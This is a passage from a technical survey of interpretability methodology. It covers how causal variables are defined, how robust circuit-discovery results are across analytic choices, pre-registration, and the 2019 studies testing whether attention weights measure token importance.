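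Twelve of the gaps rested only on conventional phrases of this kind. Without them, the rate falls to 47.0%, and Joshi and colleagues call 47–54% the robust conclusion. Their own checks suggest a wider range. When seven language models rated all the claims using the same instructions, the share with a gap ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 itself found gaps in 41.9% under these conditions. All seven models agreed on the rung of the wording for 34.4% of claims, and their overall agreement on wording (0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect) was below the target of 0.6 set in advance. The audit supports the conclusion that such gaps are common, but not a figure as precise as "about half".

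The disagreement isn't surprising, because words like "encodes" have no settled meaning in the field. Even Joshi and colleagues put "encodes" on the highest rung in their audit instructions but give "X encodes Y" as an example of an association in their checklist for researchers. By the checklist's standard, a probing study that uses the word has no gap. The safest remedy, also on the checklist, is for researchers to write down exactly what they measured, such as "probe accuracy for is_plural on layer 8".

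### Precise but badly chosen variables

A variable may be exactly defined and still be unsuitable for the question. In the standard example, from *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004), hypothetical researchers conclude that high total cholesterol causes heart disease. They don't know that total cholesterol includes both LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In a simplified version, each kind is either low or high, and total cholesterol is medium when one is high and the other is low.

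Suppose someone sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 if HDL is high and LDL is low, and 0.8 if HDL is low and LDL is high. The instruction "set total cholesterol to medium" is exact, but it doesn't determine which combination the patient will have. Spirtes and Scheines call this an *ambiguous manipulation*.

A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If the trial used a drug that produced high HDL and low LDL, it would find a 0.1 probability of heart disease. The results wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have led to 0.8. In a study that only observed people, 61% of those with medium total cholesterol would have heart disease, because most of them would have high LDL, going by Spirtes and Scheines's figures for how common each combination of HDL and LDL is. *Causal Consistency of Structural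 Equation Models* (2017) describes a similar problem in real dietary experiments, some of which found that higher total cholesterol led to less heart disease while others found the opposite.

The two-token example has the same structure. "Set A's attention weight to zero" doesn't specify whether B's weight is 0.3 or 1, and the effect on the output depends on which it is.

A combined variable can still be suitable for some purposes. In another of Spirtes and Scheines's examples, both ways of reaching medium total cholesterol lead to a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so that effect is definite. The effect on a different disease, which depends only on HDL, remains ambiguous. Dong (2022) concludes in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that an intervention is well defined only relative to a particular effect. Likewise, a direction in a network might be a suitable variable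 for predicting whether the model refuses but not how politely it refuses.

Dong credits the philosopher James Woodward, among others, with the rule that a variable X is suitable for studying an effect on Y only if there are well-defined interventions on X with respect to Y. Woodward also described an *ideal* intervention, which overrides the usual causes of X, affects Y only through X, and is unrelated to any other causes of Y. Many simple experiments on language models don't meet all these conditions. For example, deleting the word "dull" from a film review also changes the position of every later word, which might affect the model's rating independently of what "dull" means. Replacing the word with a neutral one of the same length would come closer to the ideal. Dong allows that non-ideal interventions can still be good enough, depending on the study's purpose and the available data.

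Researchers disagree about whether they must specify how they would change a variable. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018) discusses body mass index, a crude measure of obesity based on weight and height. It argues that researchers should ideally describe obesity using many separate factors, and that the joint effect of these factors on illness is well defined even if nobody specifies how to change them.

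In Spirtes and Scheines's example, once a patient's LDL and HDL are both known, it no longer matters for heart disease whether a drug or a diet produced them. Similarly, in a neural network with the chain H₁ → H₂ → Y, the complete activation H₂ determines the output Y, however H₂ was produced. But a complete activation may contain thousands of numbers, and nobody would call a list of them an interpretation. If a researcher instead summarises them as "caution" or "refusal", the variable becomes ambiguous, because many different changes to the activation could count as "reducing the model's caution", and they may have different effects. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) warns that variables in brain research may also be too coarse for manipulating them to have a definite result.

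### Neurons, features or circuits?

Interpretability researchers usually summarise a network in terms of neurons, features or circuits. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that the choice of unit is itself a hypothesis. Researchers tend to assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave promising results. In the prefrontal cortex, some neurons respond selectively to particular aspects of a task. But Rigotti and co-authors could decode these aspects from the population's activity after excluding those neurons, so a study of individually selective neurons would have missed much of the organisation. Single neurons can also matter, since Bau and co-authors found individual units in image networks whose manipulation changed the networks' behaviour.

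Hu and colleagues recommend testing the neighbouring levels. If a single neuron seems to handle refusal, a researcher can check whether the rest of the layer carries the same information. If a pattern across the whole layer seems to handle it, they can check whether a few neurons would be enough. Hu and colleagues don't expect researchers to examine every level, but they give no rule for when to stop. They support their principles with examples from neuroscience and interpretability, but offer no comparison showing that researchers who follow them reach better conclusions.

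Their other principles also affect which variables a claim needs. The most basic is that every inference depends on how something is measured. Another distinguishes information that is present in a network from information that the network uses. Grootswagers and co-authors could decode an object's category from many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised the object. A claim that a network uses information therefore needs behaviour, or at least a later stage of processing, as a dependent variable.

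An interpretation should also distinguish whether a component matters from what it does. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover. According to Hu and colleagues, this is because sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits that receive signals from the region. Neural networks can also compensate for damage, and Rushing and Nanda found that how much they compensate varies with the input. A single number for the drop in performance therefore combines the component's contribution with the response of everything after it.

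To find out what a component does, Hu and colleagues advise predicting which intermediate quantities should change and which should not. "Handles refusal" might mean that layer 12 detects harmful requests or that it starts an apology. The intervention should also change the model's answer to whether a request is harmful if the layer detects harm, but not if it only starts an apology. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two, so the claim needs a second dependent variable.

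Sometimes the independent variable has to be a combination of interventions. Li and co-authors studied mice that had to remember which movement to make after a delay. When they briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced it in both halves, the activity did not recover by the end of the delay. Apparently, each half could restore the other. Someone who had silenced only one half might have concluded that the memory didn't depend on this area.

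The last principle is to look for what stays the same across conditions and then reconsider the original choice of level. Hu et al. cite work by Tigges et al. and Merullo et al. in which a circuit's algorithm stayed relatively consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. Gerasimov et al. similarly found that individual features in sparse autoencoders can be unstable but occupy reproducible subspaces.

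Defining variables by a procedure matters for any claim that should apply beyond one network. "Direction v in layer 12" has no definite meaning in a retrained model, because layer 12 may work differently there. A researcher can instead define v as, for example, the difference between a layer's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and give a rule for choosing the layer. Others can then follow the same procedure in their own models and test whether the claim holds.

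## Do conclusions change when the variables are defined differently?

Researchers who define their variables exactly still have to choose between definitions, such as two ways of corrupting a prompt or two ways of scoring an answer. Results can differ because the experiments test different things, as with the two ways of removing a word, and then both results may be correct. They can also differ because of noise or a defect in one of the methods, and then at least one result is unreliable. Much of the disagreement about circuits is over which of these explains a difference in results.

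### Two ways to corrupt a prompt

Activation patching needs a corrupted prompt, and Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of making one. *Token replacement* replaces the key words with similar ones, for example "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum". *Gaussian noise* keeps the words but adds large random values to the numbers that represent them. Meng and co-authors had used noise to argue that the language model GPT-2 XL retrieves facts mainly in its early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak with noise, around layer 16, but it almost disappeared with token replacement. Across several versions of the experiment, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

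Zhang and Nanda then studied indirect object identification, the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They patched each attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer. They identified different heads as important with noise than with token replacement, whichever metric they used. With noise, one head that normally helps by detecting the repeated name seemed to harm performance.

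Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the network into states it never encountered in training. Certain heads copy the name they attend to, and on ordinary prompts they give "Mary" 0.58 of their attention. Token replacement only reverses the roles of the two names. After noise, the heads divide their attention almost evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John", so the noise has disturbed the heads as well as removing information. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend token replacement where possible but don't dismiss results from noise. On some arithmetic tasks, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

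The choice of corrupted word also mattered. Corrupting the second "John" missed most of the three name-copying heads, while corrupting "Mary" and the first "John" revealed all of them with almost every technique. The experiments trace different information through the network, so these results don't conflict.

Using probability as the metric can miss heads that lower the score of the right name. This circuit has two such heads, and probability detected only one of them. Token replacement had already reduced the right name's probability to 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Zhang and Nanda's detection rule required a fall of about 0.027, nearly all that remained, so a harmful head could hardly meet it.

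### One circuit, many scores

Wang and co-authors, who first described the circuit for this task, gave it a faithfulness score of 87%, meaning that the circuit kept 87% of the network's logit difference between the right and wrong names when they ablated everything else. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders scored the same circuit while varying whether they ablated whole components or only the connections between them (*edges*), whether they substituted an average or an activation from another prompt, and whether they ablated at every word position. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The combination closest to Wang's own description of the circuit had a median score well above 100%, which means that the circuit alone produced a larger logit difference in favor of the right name than the whole network did.

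Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the full network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 100%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit, and that a few individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

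Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute such extreme values mostly to the division. If the full network responds only weakly to a prompt, the denominator is close to zero, so a small discrepancy produces a very large value. Before division, the discrepancies on these prompts tended to be smaller than those on other prompts.

Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a known program, so the correct circuit should have been known. One edge carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero removes information the network needs. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under replacement. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero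 ablation but searched for it by replacement, and their three search methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues used replacement for both and adapted all three methods to work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Thousands of analyses of one behaviour

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured the combined effect of such choices. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes the system's general logic. A circuit-based account would be of little use in that documentation if a second competent analyst, using the same tool on the same system, would produce an incompatible account.

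Mahale searched for circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, taking every option for seven analytic choices from a published implementation. These options gave 18,480 planned combinations, or *specifications*. One of the seven methods for scoring edges crashed in the published software, and Mahale did not repair it, so 15,840 specifications remained. In 8,279 of them, no circuit met the required threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit. A fixed program written by Mahale turned each circuit into a claim about which layers dominate it and whether it involves few components or many, such as "early layers, distributed".

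The *flip rate* is the probability that two specifications chosen at random lead to different claims. Suppose three analysts conclude "early layers" and two conclude "late layers". They form ten pairs, of which four agree (three "early" pairs and one "late" pair), so the flip rate is 60%. In general,

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

where N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that lead to claim c. To see how much one choice matters, Mahale compared only specifications that share it. If the three "early" analysts all used one metric and the two "late" analysts another, the flip rate with the metric fixed would be zero.

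The actual flip rate was 73.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 72.5% to 73.8%. Nine different claims occurred, and if they had been equally common the rate would have been about 89%. Fixing any one choice helped only to a limited extent:

| Choice | Options that ran | Flip rate with this choice fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Method for scoring edges | 6 | 70.2% |
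| Threshold for including edges | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Mahale proposes that a provider be allowed to file a claim only if a large enough share of specifications supports it. The most lenient version of the rule requires 80%, but 41.1% of specifications supported the most common claim.

### Large circuits and small ones

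The two most common claims were "early layers, distributed" (41.1%) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). Both could be true of the same network, although Mahale considers them contradictory. The ten most important edges could lie mostly in late layers while the ten thousand most important lie mostly in early ones. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, out of 32,491 in the network, and all 2,067 specifications that selected 10,000 edges led to "early layers, distributed". Much of the 73.2% therefore comes from comparing large circuits with small ones.

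Mahale addressed this by limiting the claim to the dominant layers, without size, and comparing only circuits with equal numbers of edges. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold for instability that Mahale had set in advance. This is the study's best evidence of real conflict. The average probably understates the problem for circuits small enough to study by hand, because it includes 2,692 specifications with 5,000 edges or more, none of which conflicted with others of their size. Among circuits of up to 2,000 edges, the flip rate for the full claim was between 34% and 58%, depending on size.

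Size also distorts the comparison with chance. Among circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random ones. But when Mahale generated random circuits with the same mix of sizes as the discovered ones, the random circuits had the lower overall flip rate, at 67.7%. This is because 1,000 random edges touch all 156 of the network's components, so large random circuits all lead to the same claim.

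The size-matched result is fairer, but it is an average of opposite results:

| Edges in circuit | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 100 | 57.9% | 65.8% |
| 500 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 51.3% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

Random circuits of 1,000 edges agree perfectly although they contain no information about how the network does the task. Agreement between analyses is therefore not enough to show that a claim is accurate.

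The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the edges found in either circuit. This figure also includes pairs of circuits of different sizes. A circuit of 10 edges can share at most 0.1% with one of 10,000, and such pairs make up about 18% of the total. Two circuits of equal size may well overlap more.

### Do different circuits compute different things?

Low overlap might not matter if the circuits do the same job. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, by Bayat Makou and colleagues, provides good evidence that this can happen. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a copying task, in which the model is given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the models' training data. The circuits contained different edges, but circuits found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the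 smallest model, the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two.

Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits gave right answers on the same prompts. Both circuits were right or both were wrong on 60.3% of prompts, but two unrelated circuits that are each right half the time would match this way on 50%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

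That only partly answers the objection. The least accurate groups of circuits were right about 51% of the time, so they had barely captured the behaviour, and comparing them shows little about the network's mechanism. The most accurate were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of prompts. Their kappa was also close to zero, but in their case this means their few mistakes fell on different prompts. Different ablation methods could cause different mistakes even if the circuits worked in the same way.

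Mahale's study covers one model and one task. A planned repetition on another small model, Pythia-160m, had not been run as of August 2026. The claims also depend on the program Mahale used to produce them. The flip rate stayed between 70% and 77% with different boundaries between size classes, but a program that described what components do, instead of where they are, might give very different results. The threshold rule discarded specifications unevenly. It removed 13 of the 3,960 that used a metric called comprehensiveness and 3,083 of the 3,960 that used one called sufficiency. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the claims instead of the intended 25%.

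The flip rate also counts every published option equally, although Zhang and Nanda give good reasons to avoid some common options, and Miller and colleagues show that others correspond to different questions. The 73.2% figure is a fair measure of how much published practice varies, but analysts who had first agreed on a precise question would probably disagree less.

### Sampling, approximation and wording

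*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample. An edge's importance is its average effect over all inputs of a certain kind, but researchers can test only some of those inputs. In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of patching an edge varied across inputs with a standard deviation of about half its average. Discovery methods usually approximate the effect using gradients, and the standard deviation of these approximations often exceeded their average. The methods then include or exclude each edge, so a slight change in an edge's score can decide whether it appears in the circuit.

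Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new samples from each dataset, allowing repeats, and ran circuit discovery on each sample. Pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest requiring at least 80% overlap before calling a circuit stable. Changing the method's settings could have a larger effect than changing the data. On a task about comparing years, two versions of one method found circuits in a Llama model that overlapped by only 8.6%, although each circuit disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs. On indirect object identification, different settings also produced very different circuits, but every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs. Instability matters less there because none of the circuits described the model well.

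Better methods can remove some of this variation. The standard approximation, EAP-IG, moves gradually from the corrupted input to the clean one, and multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient. Wu, Tonin and Cevher instead multiply the change at each step by the gradient at that step, and add the results. Suppose an activation rises by 4 in the first step and 0 in the second, while the gradient is 3 and then 1. EAP-IG gives a score of 4 × 2 = 8, and the new method gives 4 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 12, because it gives no weight to the gradient where the activation isn't changing. Circuits found with the new method were at least as stable under resampling as those found with EAP-IG, and about as faithful.

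Wording still had an effect when a better formula was used. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that GPT-2 Small chose between singular and plural verbs using one of two groups of circuits, depending on the sentence template, and the two groups had almost no overlap. Méloux and colleagues had found an 80% overlap between circuits after paraphrasing. Unlike Wu, Tonin and Cevher, they averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

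Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would make "this circuit performs the task" true by definition, so no experiment could refute it. The claim would become testable again if researchers could predict which prompts belong to the set.

### Conflicting accounts of the same networks

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) bases its call for auditing on a conflict between two teams over how networks learn to combine reorderings of a list. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks represent reorderings as matrices and multiply them. Stander and co-authors proposed that neurons sort reorderings into groups, such as all those that move item 2 to position 4.

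The conflict was smaller than it looked. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that individual neurons had both of the properties the two teams had noticed. Neither team had fully explained how the neurons combine to produce an answer. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a more complete account and assessed it with compact proofs on 100 networks. Proofs based on their account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. Proofs based on Stander's account guaranteed nothing for any of them. This doesn't refute Stander's account, because a partly correct account can still be too incomplete to yield a proof.

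Lan and colleagues attribute the conflict to inconsistent methods, but that doesn't fit the case very well, since Wu, Jaburi and colleagues describe all three teams as studying the same task and type of network. The earlier teams measured different properties of the neurons, and each inferred a whole algorithm from one property. Stricter rules about metrics would not have prevented the conflict, but an early comparison of the two accounts on the same networks might have.

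Lan and colleagues want a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism, from which the field could develop guidelines for auditors. They illustrate an audit with an invented study of a model that reads patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the results, then notice that the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When they use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one. The auditors reject the study's claim and ask for a new study with metrics registered in advance.

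The two metrics can conflict in this way only if the model also gives some probability to words other than the two labels, because a component can then shift probability from those words to "urgent". Logit difference is the better choice if the hospital compares the two labels, but probability may be the right variable if the hospital raises an alarm whenever the probability of "urgent" passes a certain level.

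### Registering choices in advance

In *pre-registration*, researchers record their hypotheses, methods and decision rules before they see the results. This prevents them from trying several metrics and reporting only the most favourable one. Mahale registered the plan before the main run and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated scoring, took a similar precaution. After a pilot with 40 neurons, the researchers registered a test on 400, wrote down the wording for three possible outcomes, and ruled out later exclusions. Another rule required a trained scorer to keep at least half its score when the explanation was blank. It kept 12%, and they reported the result as "not shown".

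Pre-registration doesn't settle which variable is right, so two honest analysts can register different metrics and reach different conclusions. A registered comparison can also be misleading, like Mahale's overall comparison with random circuits, which made sense only after the results were broken down by size. Pre-registration is also a weaker safeguard here than in a clinical trial, where the data don't exist yet, because anyone can run a public model privately before registering a plan.

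Reporting results across many specifications addresses the disagreement between analysts more directly, because it can show when a claim holds. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) describes 480 analyses of brain scans from 182 patients and 181 controls. Their collaborators' claims were supported within identifiable families of analyses, so the researchers qualified the claims instead of rejecting them. A claim about a circuit could likewise specify the ablation method and the number of edges for which it holds.

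Another option is to combine the analyses. *The Parliament in the Model* presents CIRCUS, a method that runs circuit discovery with many settings and keeps the edges that appear in more than half of the runs. The shared edges that Bayat Makou and colleagues found suggest that this can work well. But if a network has two interchangeable routes to the same answer, and each appears in exactly half of the runs, the rule discards both.

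Any such summary also depends on which specifications it includes. Under Mahale's proposed filing rule, the provider would declare the range of defensible analyses and cite a source for each option, but could raise agreement by leaving out inconvenient options. Vague claims would also pass more easily. When claims mentioned only the dominant layers, which reduced the possible claims from nine to three, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 57.3%. A claim as vague as "several layers contribute" might hold under every specification. A regulator would therefore have to require both that most analyses support a claim and that the claim rule something out.

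## What happened when attention weights were tested as a measure of importance?

In 2019, four groups of researchers tested the popular interpretation that a token's attention weight shows how important the token is to the output. They reached different conclusions, partly because they meant different things by "importance". Rizzo and colleagues nevertheless say that research disproved the interpretation.

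Treating attention weights as a measure of importance seemed natural because a token with a weight of 0 contributes nothing to the layer's weighted sum. The weights also make appealing pictures, such as a film review with each word shaded by its weight. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) describe the view as common and mention that one of them had presented a form of attention as making models interpretable.

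The interpretation defined neither of its variables. Even removing a token can mean several different experiments, as the two-token example showed, and the effect could be a change in the predicted class, its probability or the accuracy over a whole dataset.

Most of the networks in these studies also differed from current language models. A recurrent network called a BiLSTM read the text word by word in both directions and produced a list of numbers for each word, its *hidden state*. A single attention layer then combined the hidden states for a classifier. Because each hidden state could contain information from the whole text, a high weight on the word "dull" might have been due to the surrounding words as much as to "dull" itself.

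### Comparing attention with other measures

Jain and Wallace trained BiLSTMs to classify texts such as film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about a passage, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. The other was based on *leave-one-out*, which measures how much the output changes when each word is deleted in turn.

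Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On long film reviews from IMDB, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about 69% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Across all tasks, the averages ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple layer that processed each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

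Low agreement doesn't show which ranking is wrong, and Jain and Wallace don't claim that gradients or leave-one-out give the true answer. On average, those two agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. Noise probably doesn't explain this difference. Long texts contain many irrelevant words whose order is mostly noise, but that should have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out just as much. Agreement with attention improved with the simple layer, which suggests that the BiLSTM caused much of the disagreement by mixing information between words.

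### Different weights, same prediction

In their other main experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights, kept everything else in the network fixed, and measured the change in the predicted probabilities. They first shuffled each text's weights among its words 100 times and took the median change. Then they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

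For one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of only 0.006, and the search found weights that emphasised "was" instead without changing the prediction. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction. They found similar results for most tasks. Patients with diabetes were an exception. Taking weight away from a few words in their records did change the prediction, probably because those words were enough to establish the diagnosis.

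Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison of rankings but objected to this experiment. The network had learned to compute its weights together with everything else, and Jain and Wallace had replaced them with weights that no trained network was known to produce. They had also chosen new weights separately for each text, which made alternatives easy to find. For a classifier with two classes, the score before conversion to a probability is, apart from a constant,

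score = Σ αⱼsⱼ

where αⱼ is the weight of word j and sⱼ is the score that its hidden state would produce alone. Suppose three words have scores of 2, 4 and 6. The weights (0, 1, 0) give a total of 4, and so do the weights (½, 0, ½), although they emphasise completely different words. An average IMDB review has 179 weights to adjust and only one total to preserve.

The example also shows why alternative weights don't prove that a word is unimportant. With the weights (0, 1, 0), the middle word supplies the entire score, so only changes to its hidden state would change the prediction. Jain and Wallace showed that other weights could have led to the same prediction, but the middle word could still be the only one that mattered.

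The shuffling result is harder to dismiss because nobody chose the shuffled weights to preserve the prediction. If it hardly matters which hidden states receive the high weights, the hidden states probably contain much the same information. But measuring the change in probability may have made shuffling seem to matter less than it did. The network gave the "waste" review a 0.01 probability of being positive, which is already close to zero. The score could have fallen from −4.6 to −8 while the probability changed by less than 0.01, so measuring the score might have revealed larger effects.

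### Removing the items with the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. This tests the importance of the hidden states that the attention layer receives, rather than the original words, so it is easier for attention to pass. Their networks sorted questions from Yahoo Answers by topic and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp by rating, with five or ten classes. The final attention layer weighted hidden states for individual words in some networks and for whole sentences in others. The dependent variables were the change in the output probabilities and whether the predicted class changed.

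Removing the item with the highest weight usually affected the probabilities more than removing a random item. When the random item had the larger effect, the two items usually had similar weights. But in recurrent networks with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset. For another 8% to 12%, the class changed only when the highest-weighted sentence was removed, and for 1% to 3%, only when the random sentence was removed.

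Redundancy may explain why the top sentence so rarely made a difference. If several sentences in a question are clearly about sport, the network can lose any one of them and still identify the topic. The attention weights could then correctly indicate which sentence contributed most, even though the network could have identified the topic without it.

Serrano and Smith's next experiment is more informative because the same redundancy affects every ranking it compares. They removed items in order of attention weight until the predicted class changed, and then did the same with items ranked by gradient. A good ranking should need few removals. In 10 of the 16 networks that mixed information between words or sentences, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those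 where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

Serrano and Smith conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance. This is a fair summary, and a much weaker claim than saying attention is not an explanation.

### Wiegreffe and Pinter's own tests

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the networks needed attention. They trained BiLSTMs with all the attention weights in a text fixed at the same value and compared them with ordinary BiLSTMs. On two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell by less than 0.01, so they excluded these datasets from their other tests. They then trained a simpler network that processed each word separately, and gave it attention weights from different sources.

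| Network and source of weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |

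The simple network did best with the BiLSTM's weights, so those weights must contain useful information about which words matter for the task. But this does not show that the BiLSTM relied on those words. A teacher's underlining may help a student understand a text even if the teacher didn't need it.

They also trained eight BiLSTMs that differed only in their random starting points. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between these networks that the alternatives Jain and Wallace had found seemed less surprising. The weights for short film reviews were much more stable.

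Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to imitate an ordinary BiLSTM's predictions while using different attention weights. Training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where a is the new network and b is the original. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities, and the KL term rewards differences between their weights. On all four datasets in the table, they found networks that were about as accurate as the originals but had substantially different weights. On a scale from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no words in common, the average difference was between 0.41 and 0.51. Alternatives therefore existed even under their stricter conditions, though they were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found for individual texts.

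The simple network usually performed poorly with the alternative weights. When the weights came from imitators trained to differ even more, its F1 score fell to 0.592 on short film reviews and 0.700 on IMDB, although it was 0.932 on anaemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter take the low scores as evidence that ordinary attention learns something meaningful. The existence of imitators also doesn't prove that the original weights are unfaithful, because two networks can reach the same predictions by different methods, and each network's weights might accurately describe its own method. For example, networks can do modular addition with either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

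### Does it depend on the task?

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, suspected that the negative results arose because studies had mostly tested the classification of single texts. They also tested tasks with two texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and translation from English to German. They either made all the attention weights equal or shuffled them, then measured performance over a whole dataset. The table shows results for their recurrent networks. Translation is scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

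| Task | Normal score | Change with equal weights throughout training and testing | Change with equal weights in testing only | Change with shuffled weights in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| Questions about news (CNN) | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
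| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

The results for reviews reveal a weakness in Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights. A network that has equal weights from the start can learn to do without attention, but a network trained with ordinary attention loses about six points when its weights are made equal afterwards. Training with equal weights therefore shows whether the task requires attention, but gives little evidence of whether an ordinary network uses it.

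The large drops in accuracy on sentence pairs are weaker evidence that attention weights measure importance than they appear. In the network shown in the table, the classifier receives only a weighted sum of the first sentence's hidden states, and the second sentence affects the answer only through the weights. Making the weights equal therefore hides the second sentence from the classifier, and accuracy falls to about 34%, roughly what guessing among the three possible answers would give. The drop shows that the weights carry essential information, but the words with high weights needn't be the important ones. The network could be using the pattern of weights as a code, like the Trojan explanations that Jacovi and Goldberg described.

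Vashishth and colleagues explain the small drops on single texts by arguing that attention there works as a *gate*, which controls how much of each word the layer lets through. Before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, each depends only on its word's hidden state and on fixed parameters. They conclude that such weights do not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. That doesn't follow, because a gate that lets through "terrible" and blocks "the" would reveal a good deal about a prediction.

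They also found that shuffling the attention weights in BERT or in a translation transformer made performance considerably worse, even when BERT was given single texts. This is an important limit on the earlier results, because current language models are transformers.

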